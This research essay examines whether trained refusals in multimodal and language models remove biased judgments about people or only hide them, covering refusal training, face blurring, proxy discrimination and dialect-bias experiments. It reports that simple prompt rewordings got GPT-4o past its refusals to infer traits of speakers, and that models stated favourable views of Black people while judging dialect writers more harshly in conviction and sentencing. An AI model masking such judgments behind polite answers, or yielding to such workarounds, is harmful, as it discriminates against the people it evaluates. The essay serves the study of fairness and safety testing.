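# Do modality-specific refusals leave the underlying judgment untouched?

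## What a modality-specific refusal is and where it acts

A modality-specific refusal is an AI model's trained tendency to decline a kind of request when the input or the required output is in one particular modality (text, image or audio). Many of these refusals cover questions about people, such as who is in a photograph, what race that person is, or how intelligent a speaker sounds.

Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, showed AI-generated faces to one OpenAI model and one Google model and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models declined, typically replying that appearance does not reveal sexual orientation. Yet both usually complied when asked to edit a face to look gay.

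The refusal is a fine answer to the question, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about the model because very different models could produce the same sentence. One model might not associate faces with sexual orientation at all. Another might associate them strongly and refuse when asked, while the association still affects the stories it writes about a pictured person or the advice it gives about them. Anyone relying on the refusal to protect against discrimination needs to know which of these models they have.

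### How a multimodal model is built and taught to decline

Most vision-language models, which read images and text together, have three parts. An encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A projection, often a small network or a single matrix, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, or backbone, then passes the picture and word vectors through its layers as a single sequence and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

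In symbols, the encoder produces vectors v₁, …, vₙ from the image, and the projection P maps each one to hᵢ = P(vᵢ). The backbone takes these projected vectors, followed by the question's tokens t₁, …, tₘ, and computes p(next token | h₁, …, hₙ, t₁, …, tₘ). Speech can enter the same way, through an audio encoder. Some models are more integrated. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network, trained end to end, that processes all text, image and audio.

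This design limits what a refusal can do. The picture usually comes before the question, and each position in the sequence can draw only on earlier positions. The backbone's activations at the picture positions are therefore identical whether the user asks about the person's hat or the person's sexual orientation, so a refusal cannot remove the face from those positions only for the forbidden question. Either training has degraded what the model extracts from faces in general, which would also somewhat worsen its answers to every other question about them, or all the extracted information is still there and later processing produces the refusal.

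Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training, when developers show them examples of the behaviour they want. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the prompt is a photo of a person with the question "What is this person's personality type?" and the desired reply is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI collected such prompts from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and had people review them before adding them to the training data. For requests about illegal acts, it started from existing text prompts. GPT-4 picked out the two most harmful phrases in each, and OpenAI replaced each phrase with a picture from the web, such as an image of a knife. After training, the model declined 100% of ungrounded requests (those asking for a conclusion that the image and text do not support)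 and 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's own tests.

All of this training works on the wording of the reply. The usual fine-tuning loss on one example is −log p(r | x, q), where x is the image, q is the question and r is the refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces that loss with a reward for replies that people prefer. Neither has a term for what the model has inferred about the person. OpenAI also scored the style of the refusals, and the share that were suitably short rose from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded requests. Training of this kind adjusts weights throughout the network, so it could weaken the inference as a side effect, though the objective doesn't require that.

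### What "judgment" can mean

The word "judgment" covers three things that a model can do separately. It can *perceive* an attribute, such as that a face looks like an older woman's. It can *associate* the attribute with traits, such as being kindly or bad with computers. And it can *use* the attribute in a decision, for instance by ranking the woman lower for a programming job.

The refusals that OpenAI described in 2023 match the first two fairly well. Requests for "sensitive traits" such as age and race are requests to state a perception. "Ungrounded inferences" are mostly associations, and OpenAI's examples are "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" Neither category covers use. A user who wants a shortlist of applicants doesn't ask about race or age, so the model has no forbidden question to decline.

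Sexual orientation shows why the three should be kept separate. A face does not display it, so the models drew on an association between a word and a look when they edited those photographs. This does not show that they would sort photographs of real people by that look, and it is even weaker evidence that they would treat anyone worse for it.

From here on, "judgment" means an inference or evaluation inside the model that changes its outputs, whether or not the model states it. For example, an unstated preference for one applicant counts as a judgment only if it changes an output.

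### Removal, suppression and route blocking

A model's judgment can affect its outputs by many routes, where a route is one combination of input, question and output. Refusal training closes at least one route, and the judgment may then be in one of three states. Under *removal*, the judgment is gone. Under *suppression*, it remains somewhere in the network but no longer affects any output. Under *route blocking*, it remains and still affects outputs on other routes.

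Researchers can look for the difference by asking the model directly to state the judgment, or by giving it an indirect task whose result would differ if the model were using the judgment. For example, they can ask for a character sketch of each of two people whose photographs differ in only one cue. They can also examine the network's activations.

| | Direct question, same modality | Direct question, another modality | Indirect task | Measurement inside the network |
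|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Model declines; if a rewording gets past the refusal, the answer does not follow the cue | No trace of the judgment | Same result whatever the cue | No judgment to find |
| Suppression | Model declines | No trace of the judgment | Same result whatever the cue | Judgment is readable, but altering it changes no output |
| Route blocking | Model declines | Model states the judgment, unless the refusal extends to that modality | Result shifts with the cue | Judgment is readable, and altering it changes outputs on open routes |

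The model declines in all three rows, so a refusal rate, however high, cannot be used to distinguish between them. Indirect tasks are more informative. A clear shift in behaviour with the cue on one task is enough to establish route blocking, but null results cover only the tasks tried. Removal and suppression predict the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires a measurement inside the network.

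Asking a model directly in another modality can also mislead, because refusals can carry over between modalities. OpenAI found that the refusals it had trained into GPT-4o's text replies largely transferred to speech, with 95% of text replies and 93% of audio replies passing the same safety test. A model that declines in both modalities may have learned a broader refusal rather than changed its underlying judgment.

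Real models may also not match any one row exactly. Training could weaken a judgment without removing it, or make a model less able to apply a stereotype to faces while leaving it able to apply the same stereotype to written descriptions. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes of prompt got GPT-4o past its refusals to infer things about speakers, and that its answers then had "non-trivial accuracy", so complete removal looks doubtful for at least one model.

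### Where in a product the refusal sits

The table assumes that the refusal comes from the model's trained weights. In a commercial product it may come from somewhere else entirely.

On Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, the model may never see an unblurred face. De Angeli (2025), a customer, reported in *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* that GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini would comment on a person's posture but not their expression, and called the face blurry when asked about it. Both models described expressions when used through OpenAI's own service. A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure blurs any face it detects before passing the image on, and that customers cannot turn this off. Microsoft had already announced the practice in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure OpenAI Service* (Feyisetan, 2023),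 which said the system would "first blur faces before processing" but that the model might still recognise a popular athlete from a numbered team jersey. The models' failure to describe expressions on Azure therefore came from the blurring, not from what they had learned.

Blurring goes back to the first public trials of GPT-4's vision. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) warned the app's blind and low-vision users that OpenAI's engine might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* describes similar blocks in other chatbots. Microsoft's Bing Chat told users that it would blur pictures of people, and Google's Bard deleted them. Google's visual search tool, Lens, however, correctly identified OpenAI's chief executive from a photo.

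A refusal can also come from a separate filter. For GPT-4V, OpenAI used software to extract any text from each image, then scored that text for harmful content. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), its newer voice models run inside a system that checks speech during the conversation and can steer or interrupt a reply, or end the call. These models also pass harder work to other OpenAI models, so the safety training behind an answer may belong to a different model from the one speaking. Microsoft's *Transparency note* describes a further layer on Azure, where Microsoft places its own guardrails around OpenAI's models.

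It is difficult to tell a filter from a trained refusal without access to the system. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, tried with 497 memes from a hate-speech dataset. GPT-4o mini refused 144 of them. They sent those 144 images again without the accompanying text; the model refused 72 and accepted 72, and they concluded that two filters, one for images and one for text, cut in before the model can reason about the meme as a whole. That is more than the test can bear. A refusal in the weights could produce the same split. And when the image passes on its own, the trigger may have been the text, as they assume, or it may have been the combination, which is exactly what a model that reads both would react to. (Their table of results also sums to 487 memes, where the text gives 343.)

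A refusal can also come from instructions in the system prompt, a standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. In August 2024, Anthropic's Claude was instructed in its system prompt to respond "as if it is completely face blind", according to Willison (2024), in *26th August 2024*. Willison wondered whether the same models might handle faces better through the programming interface.

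Blurring withholds evidence from the model, a filter stops text or speech on its way in or out, and an instruction adds words to the prompt. None of these changes the model's weights. Only a refusal trained into the weights could have changed the underlying judgment, so that is the kind to test. An experiment on a commercial product first has to rule out blurring, filters and instructions as the cause of a refusal, which an outsider often can't do. Using a model with downloadable weights avoids most of this difficulty, as does testing with the system-level protections switched off, which OpenAI arranged for red teamers working on GPT-Live.

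### What developers have told their models to decline

GPT-4V declined to say who was in a picture or whether two pictures showed the same person. It also declined most requests for sensitive traits, and it declined ungrounded inferences about people as a class. OpenAI reported that it could steer the model to refuse identification requests more than 98% of the time and reduce its accuracy to 0%. The tests used photographs of celebrities, members of Congress, and employees, who stood in for private individuals.

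If the identification test used the five-option format that OpenAI describes for its accuracy tests, a model that knew nothing and guessed would have scored about 20%, so the 0% score would mean that the model was not choosing an answer. OpenAI's charts of how well the model could pick out individuals, and name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single image, also suggest that the refusals hid an ability rather than removed it. The history of the ungrounded inferences is similar. Early versions of GPT-4V frequently produced stereotypes when testers had them choose between options and explain the choice. Given a picture of a woman and asked to advise her, the model focused on body weight. OpenAI responded by having the model refuse such requests about people, which it called "a conservative approach".

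Under the rules OpenAI set for GPT-4o in 2024, the model was to refuse to identify a speaker by voice but could identify one from the words. If asked who is speaking in a recording of a stranger saying "four score and seven years ago", it should name Abraham Lincoln, but it should decline if the recording is of a celebrity reading a random sentence. The question is the same in both cases, so the refusal depends only on whether the answer would come from the voice or the words. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% at release, and correct compliance rose from 70% to 83%. GPT-4o was also to refuse to infer a speaker's race, intelligence, gender identity or sexual preference, but to give a hedged answer about accent or nationality. It responded correctly to these requests 84% of the time, up from 60%.

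More recent documents give less detail on these points. The July 2026 card for GPT-Live lists identifying speakers and sensitive traits among its red-teaming topics, but gives no refusal rule or refusal rate for either. Its scores cover topics such as self-harm, illicit behaviour and emotional reliance. For images, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card uses a measure called "not_unsafe", which both a refusal and a harmless answer would presumably pass.

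*Contextual identity laundering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's vision documentation, which says Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so." The post criticizes the documentation for blurring the line between a limit on capability and a safety restriction, and the quoted sentence does use both "cannot" and "refuses".

Developers differ a good deal in practice. When the blogger minimaxir (2025) gave several models a street photograph of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL named both. *VISTA* (2026) compared six models on questions about pictured people. Two declined between 35% and 65% of the time, depending on the group shown, and the other four never declined more than 2.2% of the time.

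The two models in *VISTA* that refused frequently did so at different rates for different ethnic groups. Qwen2-VL declined for 50.8% of Asian faces and 35.4% of Black faces, and Phi-3.5-Vision declined for 64.7% of Asian faces and 49.1% of Middle Eastern ones. Qwen2-VL usually explained that one should not judge people by appearance, but it gave that explanation more often for some groups than for others. Unless some other difference between the sets of photographs accounts for the gap, the model's perception of ethnicity influenced its decision to refuse, which means a refusal can itself reveal a judgment.

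Refusals also vary with the person asking. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4V classify pictured people as men or women, and kept the image and task fixed while the prompt presented the user as male, female, non-binary or transgender. The model refused significantly more often for transgender and non-binary users. An inability to read gender from the image cannot explain this difference, because the image stayed the same. The result fits a refusal added on top of intact perception better than it fits removal of that perception, although comparing replies cannot show what the network computed when it refused.

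## Fairness through unawareness and discrimination by proxy

Lenders and employers have long tried to prevent discrimination by leaving race, sex and similar attributes out of the information they use to decide. Researchers call this rule fairness through unawareness. It is simpler than training a model to refuse, and its weakness is well understood mathematically, so it is a useful comparison for a refusal.

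### What the rule requires

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives the usual definition of fairness through unawareness, which is that an algorithm is fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes, meaning traits such as race or sex that anti-discrimination law covers. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, writes the protected attribute as Z, a person's other features as X and the predicted outcome as Ŷ. A predictor with full information computes Ŷ(X, Z), while an unaware one computes Ŷ(X). *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) states the same rule as a condition on a classifier's decisions, c(x, 0) = c(x, 1) for every x, so two people who differ only in their group label must get the same decision.

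X can still contain proxies for the attribute that the developer removed. A surname carries information about ethnicity, and a postcode often carries information about race. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called this "redundant encoding" in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They argued that deleting the Facebook fields for a man's sex and the sex he is interested in would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had already predicted this about men from the orientation of their male friends.

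Redlining, in which a lender avoids whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is the best-known case of discrimination by proxy. It is usually deliberate, but such discrimination doesn't need intent. Dwork and colleagues point out that a redundant encoding can have its effect without anyone recognizing it. A learning algorithm adjusts to whatever predicts the outcome, and if past decisions followed ethnicity, surnames will help predict them.

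"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes a remedy that treats similar people similarly. It requires D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where M(x) is the distribution of outcomes for person x, D measures how far apart two such distributions are, and d measures how different two people are for the task at hand. Someone has to supply d, though, and comparing people from different groups may require knowing what the same data mean in each group. An unaware system gives up that knowledge.

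### How much of a gap survives

Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants, A and B, and has approved 70% of group A and 50% of group B. A developer trains a model to predict these decisions without the group label. The model's only input is the applicant's neighbourhood, which is either north or south. In group A, 90% live in the north, and in group B, 90% live in the south. Suppose also that the bank's decisions depended only on group, so neighbourhood made no difference within a group.

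The model's best prediction for a northern applicant is the past approval rate in the north, where nine in ten applicants belong to group A:

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%.

The prediction for the south is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%. Nine tenths of group A get the northern prediction and a tenth get the southern one, so the group's average is 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 52% = 66.4%. Group B's average is 53.6%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.8, which is 64% of its original size.

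The general formula is short. Let m be the rate at which the proxy matches the group, and let r_A and r_B be the past approval rates. The two neighbourhoods' predictions differ by

[m r_A + (1 − m) r_B] − [(1 − m) r_A + m r_B] = (2m − 1)(r_A − r_B).

The share of group A living in the north exceeds the share of group B by m − (1 − m), which is again 2m − 1. Multiplying the two gives the gap between the groups' averages, (2m − 1)²(r_A − r_B). With m = 0.9, the fraction of the original gap that survives is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The factor is squared because the proxy mixes the groups once when the model learns and again when the bank applies it. The surviving fraction ranges from 0, when the proxy is no better than a coin toss, to 1, when it is perfect.

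The model might also have a second proxy of the same strength, such as surname, that is independent of neighbourhood within each group. Both proxies would then point to group A for 81% of group A and 1% of group B. A person for whom both point to A belongs to group A with probability 81/82, so the model predicts 69.8%. When both point to B it predicts 50.2%, and when they disagree, as they do for 18% of each group, it predicts 60%. The average prediction is about 67.8% for group A and 52.2% for group B, so 78% of the original gap remains. This fraction is now (2m − 1)² / (m² + (1 − m)²), or 0.64/0.82. A third such proxy raises it to about 90%.

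Weak proxies also add up. A single proxy that matches the group 70% of the time preserves 16% of the gap, but ten such proxies, if independent within each group, together preserve about 73%. Real proxies, such as surnames and neighbourhoods, are correlated with each other, so each new one usually adds less than this.

These figures are average predictions, but a bank has to turn predictions into decisions. If it approves everyone the one-proxy model scores above 60%, it approves the whole north and nobody in the south. That is 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap four times as large as the one in the old decisions. So withholding the label can widen the gap in approvals even when the predictions look more equal.

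Results on real data are similarly mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) removed the protected attribute from models in four policy settings. This made the models for education crowdfunding and student outcomes somewhat fairer, but disparities remained in both, and the student models lost some precision. Removal had no effect in a housing safety task and made models for inmates' mental health somewhat less fair on average.

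### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination that are relevant to the bank. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on the protected attribute, or discriminating intentionally by some other means. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral produces worse outcomes for one group. Fairness through unawareness addresses disparate treatment, at least in its narrow sense, but does not guarantee against disparate impact.

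Kilbertus describes a simple measure of impact that compares the rates at which the two groups get the good outcome, P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) and P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1). In the old decisions, the lower rate was 50/70, or 71%, of the higher one. If the bank approved people at random with the probabilities that the one-proxy model predicts, the ratio would be 53.6/66.4, or 81%. The traditional benchmark in US employment cases is 80%, so this model would just pass, even though nearly two-thirds of the gap in approval rates would remain.

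A gap in outcomes doesn't prove discrimination. Kilbertus cites Berkeley admissions in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Once department was taken into account, women's rate was slightly higher. Similarly, a model that gives different answers about photographs of two groups may be responding to their clothes or the setting. Matched inputs, which differ only in the cue being tested, are a better test of whether the model treats the groups differently.

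The boundary between the two ideas is also disputed. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, recall that married couples complained about the Apple Card after finding that wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender, which addresses treatment rather than the outcome the couples were complaining about. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, also notes that using a strong enough proxy may itself amount to disparate treatment. If so, removing the label doesn't even rule out disparate treatment.

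In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from its regulation on equal credit. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize liability for disparate impact. A neutral criterion that a lender adopts as a proxy still counts as intentional disparate treatment, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, so lenders now have more reason to ask which of their inputs are proxies. The rule may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over it in October. Rouzer (2026) reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

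### A test for proxy capacity

Proxy capacity is the extent to which a feature allows someone to reconstruct the protected attribute. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes measuring it at the feature's most revealing point. Divide the feature's values into regions, find the share of people in each region who belong to the group, and take the highest share. The feature counts as a proxy if

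max over R of P(Z = 1 | X ∈ R) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the strength of evidence the test's user requires. The threshold comes from Bayes' rule in odds form. Before looking at the feature, the odds that a person belongs to the group are π/(1 − π). Learning that the person falls in region R multiplies those odds by the Bayes factor, P(X ∈ R | Z = 1) / P(X ∈ R | Z = 0). If that factor is B, the new odds are Bπ/(1 − π), which as a probability is T.

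A single cut-off for every group would be much harder to reach for small groups. With a cut-off of 95%, a feature needs a Bayes factor of 19 to count as a proxy for a group that makes up half the population, about 614 for one that makes up 3%, and only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%. Fixing the Bayes factor B instead lets the threshold T vary with group size. At B = 19, T is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and about 37% for one that makes up 3%.

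Most existing screens for proxies use an average measure of association, such as correlation or mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another). These measures can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. For example, in a pool of 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of them from a minority, 100 people might give a rare answer on the form, 92 of them from the minority. The feature barely helps predict group membership for the other 9,900 applicants, so its average association with the group is weak. A flexible model can still learn a separate rule for those 100 people.

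Sharma's simulations show how large the difference can be. For a continuous feature with one pocket of concentrated membership, the estimated maximum probability of membership was 0.91, far above the group's 20% share of the population, even though the correlation was 0.02 and the AUC was 0.52. (AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance.) For a binary feature where only 1% of people had the revealing value, the maximum was 0.92 and the AUC was 0.51.

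The test can also identify which value reveals which group. In a well-known census dataset, it flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female, whereas mutual information gives one score for both sexes. For the Asian and Pacific Islander group, mutual information also scored being born in the United States higher than being born in China, India or Vietnam, although the latter three values are the ones that point to membership.

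The results depend heavily on the settings. If regions are small enough to hold one person each, the maximum is always 100%, and even with larger regions, picking the highest of several noisy estimates inflates the result. Sharma therefore recommends a lower confidence bound. The choice of B matters even more. In the bank example, the north is 90% group A, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 9. At B = 19, which Sharma uses for illustration, the neighbourhood passes as harmless even though it accounts for 64% of the approval gap. At B = 3, which the paper uses elsewhere, the threshold is 75%, so the test flags it.

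Nor does the test look at features together. The combination of neighbourhood and surname has a Bayes factor of 81 in favour of group A, yet each feature alone still scores 9. Sharma acknowledges this limit and leaves such combinations to checks for disparate impact. The paper also offers a way to adjust a flagged feature so that it passes while keeping much of its predictive value, but passing means only that no single feature gives the group away. (Upstart funded the work and has applied for patents on the methods.)

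### Why language models cannot be unaware

The column for sex can be deleted from a loan model's data, but a language model takes in text, where information about people is spread through the wording. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) adapts fairness through unawareness to language models by requiring M(X; θ) = M(X∖A; θ), where M is the model, θ is its weights and X∖A is the input without its explicit references to social groups. Deleting the word "Muslim" from a prompt, for example, must leave the output unchanged. A model could meet this requirement and still respond to a name, a dialect or, if it takes audio, the pitch of a voice.

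Anthis and colleagues argue that for general-purpose language models unawareness is "impossible by design". The training data are unstructured and full of sensitive attributes, and models can infer an author's age, location and gender from ordinary writing. Removing the attributes also damages the text. In their example, Alice "grew up in Portugal" and therefore found a trip to South America easy. If national origin is the protected attribute, cutting "Portugal" leaves a broken sentence, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Less explicit signals are harder to remove, because doing so might mean rewriting a person's style or, in languages with gendered nouns, inventing vocabulary. Outsiders could not check the result, since developers publish too little about their training data.

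The argument is convincing about training, but it sets a stricter standard than the usual definition, which forbids only explicit use of the attribute in making a decision. Someone using a language model to screen job applications can first remove names and stated ethnicity from each one. The model would still have general information about ethnicity, as any human recruiter does, but it would have less information about the applicant's. So unawareness in one narrow task is a matter of degree. Sharma suggests going further by using a classifier to estimate P(Z | X) from the whole input and then rewriting revealing text, but has not tested this on a language model.

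Pictures make the problem harder because a person's apparent sex or age can't be deleted from a photograph of their face the way a word can be deleted from text. Removing it requires obscuring the face, which also removes the expression and much else that a user may need.

### Where unawareness has defenders

One argument for the rule is that people want it. In a survey about tools that predict reoffending, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) found that 6.0% of participants thought race should be an input, compared with 17.5% for sex and 35.5% for age. But 91.5% accepted criminal history, which can carry information about race if the police arrest some groups more readily than others.

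*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) makes another argument, this one about procedure. It holds that fairness of inputs is robust to model errors and biased data because it does not depend on what the algorithm outputs. The bank example suggests that only the verdict that the process was fair is robust. The unaware model satisfies the rule however biased its training data are, and it still passes much of that bias on.

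A stronger case comes from California, where prosecutors must make an initial charging decision from a police narrative without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, built redaction software that prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025, and measured how much information about race remained. They had a language model rate the racial cues in 1,445 police reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the person arrested was non-White. Comparing cases within the same county, they got these results:

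| Information available | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Unredacted report | 0.821 |
| After the redaction that California requires | 0.702 |
| After further redaction of places, hair and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Baseline, including county and alleged offence | 0.529 |

California's rule thus removes about two-fifths of the signal above the baseline, and the software's extra redactions remove 43% of what is left. These figures assume that the redaction misses nothing. Removing more would hide information that prosecutors need. The alleged offence can itself correlate with race, and a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English may matter to the case, so Walia and colleagues argue that a prosecutor should usually see them unaltered.

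Unawareness seems more promising here than in the bank. The worry here is that a name or description will trigger a prosecutor's unconscious bias, and a prosecutor reading one case at a time does not fit a formula to thousands of past decisions. But the study measured how well a model could guess race and did not test whether charging became fairer. The researchers also note that where most arrests involve one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor who cannot see race may assume that everyone arrested belongs to it.

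Withholding the attribute can also make everyone worse off. Suppose a spending pattern indicates reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other. A lender who doesn't know the group cannot interpret the pattern, and may find every loan too risky. *Protecting the Protected Group* constructs an example of this kind in which both groups lose all access to credit and the bank earns nothing. It also reports that an initiative against using sex in insurance widened the gap between men's and women's premiums.

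### How far the comparison with refusals goes

Microsoft's face blurring on Azure is the closest equivalent of unawareness for a vision-language model, because it removed the face before the model could process it. A trained refusal leaves the face in the input and withholds an answer, so the model is more like a loan officer who has the applicant's race on file but won't discuss it.

In that respect, a refusal is a weaker measure than removing the attribute. The bank's model kept only 64% of the gap because it had to infer group membership from an imperfect proxy. A model that can read the attribute from the picture doesn't need a proxy. Training it to decline one question doesn't constrain how it uses the attribute to answer others, so in principle the whole gap could remain.

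But the comparison also fails in a way that favours the refusing model. The surviving gap in the bank example was (2m − 1)²(r_A − r_B), and r_A − r_B, the difference in approval rates, came from the training data. If the bank had approved both groups at the same rate, even a perfect proxy would have produced no gap. The unaware model discriminated because its developer had trained it to reproduce discriminatory decisions.

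Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, show how much this matters in experiments on models that never received the protected attribute. In one, they trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays. A classifier could tell patients' sex from the images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, yet the disease detector's rates of finding real cases in men and women differed by only 1 percentage point. The gap grew to 9 points when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the diseased women in the training data as healthy, and to 48 when they relabelled all of them. The images had contained information about sex throughout, but it led to a large gap only when it helped the network predict the training labels.

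In data on reoffending, by contrast, the other features were much poorer proxies for race (an AUC of 0.69). Flipping all the favourable labels of one group only narrowed the gap from 17 points to 15. The model could not apply the false labels to only one group, so they made it less accurate for both.

A vision-language model may not have been trained on biased decisions about the people in its pictures. It has learned from human writing that includes stereotypes, but its later training may reward even-handed answers on the tasks where a stereotype would do harm. So a model that could accurately state someone's ethnicity but declines to may or may not use it when ranking applicants. The theory of proxies gives a reason to check, but establishing that the model uses ethnicity requires an experiment showing that its output changes with the cues to ethnicity.

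Refusals can hinder such checks. When Walia and colleagues looked for a language model to rate racial cues in police reports, they found that most models tended not to give strong probabilities for or against any group, possibly because of safety training. They chose Grok 4.3 because it did give strong probabilities.

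## Text experiments with names and dialects

Text gives the simplest test of whether training changes a judgment or only the stated answer, because both the direct question and the indirect task can be in text. Researchers directly ask a model to describe a group of people, and also give it a task in which only a name or a way of writing signals the group. In most of these experiments, the model has learned to give a favourable description rather than to refuse, but the same kind of training produces both responses.

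### The matched-guise method

In a matched-guise experiment, sociolinguists play listeners recordings in two languages or dialects and ask them what the speakers are like. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique to language models. It compared Standardized American English (SAE) with African American English (AAE, or AAVE in some papers), a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

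The method starts from pairs of texts that mean the same thing, in this case 2,019 tweets in AAE and their SAE translations. One tweet opens with "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", where the translation has "I am so happy". Each text goes into a prompt such as *A person who says "…" tends to be*, and the experimenter reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. The candidates were 37 adjectives, among them "intelligent" and "lazy", from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. An adjective's association with AAE is

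q(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ p(x | AAE text i) / p(x | SAE text i) ].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the SAE text and 3% after the AAE text, that pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE. The adjective's overall frequency cancels out of the ratio.

Hofmann and colleagues used nine wordings of the prompt and repeated the test with unmatched tweets, since people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. They then replaced the adjectives with occupations and verdicts. In the trial experiment, the prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a tweet unrelated to the crime.

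GPT-4's stereotypes were much more negative when dialect was the only cue to race than when the prompt named Black people. Its top adjectives were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant when the prompt named Black people, but suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant when the only cue was AAE. GPT-4 favoured conviction for 49.8% of the AAE texts and 35.3% of the SAE texts. For a defendant who had committed murder, it favoured the death penalty for 10.5% of the AAE texts and 6.2% of the SAE texts.

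The result for jobs is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Across models, the occupations most associated with AAE had lower prestige, and differences in association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. The figure for GPT-3.5 alone was 2%, which chance could easily explain, and OpenAI's interface did not return enough probabilities to run the test on GPT-4. Those were the only two models in the study trained with human feedback, so the prestige finding comes mainly from models that had not been trained to be polite about race.

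### What human-feedback training changed

To see what human-feedback training did, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5, which had some. They used two measures. Favourability is the average rating of the top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2. Stereotype strength is the average q of the adjectives that people chose for African Americans in 1933, minus the average q of the remaining adjectives.

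| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race stated | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, race stated | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Both changes in the stated stereotypes were statistically significant, but neither change in the dialect stereotypes was. A strength of 0.187 means switching from SAE to AAE makes the 1933 adjectives about a fifth more likely relative to the others.

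Each average in the dialect rows comes from few data points, so "unchanged" is a little too strong. If the prompts are treated as independent, a 95% interval calculated from the reported figures extends to an improvement in favourability of almost 0.6. Even that would be less than half of the 1.27-point improvement in the stated stereotypes, so the training affected the two very unequally.

A bigger problem is that human feedback may not have caused the difference. Hofmann and colleagues say that comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 shows the effect of human feedback "in isolation", but the version of GPT-3.5 they tested, text-davinci-003, descended from a newer base model that OpenAI had also trained on computer code. The new training data could have strengthened the dialect stereotypes while human feedback weakened them, or it could account for some of the improvement in the stereotypes the model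 stated. Human feedback is still the most likely reason for the change in stated views.

The table also complicates the paper's conclusion that human feedback teaches models to mask their racism. GPT-3 already had a gap of almost a full point between stated race and dialect before that training. The two prompts ask about different people, one about Black people in general and the other about the writer of a particular tweet. If the model had a single judgment and training hid it in answers to one prompt, the two rows should have started closer together. It looks more like the model had two associations and training improved one of them.

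### Word associations and names

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, used a test that works on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. They first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on direct questions. For example, when a benchmark question about people didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

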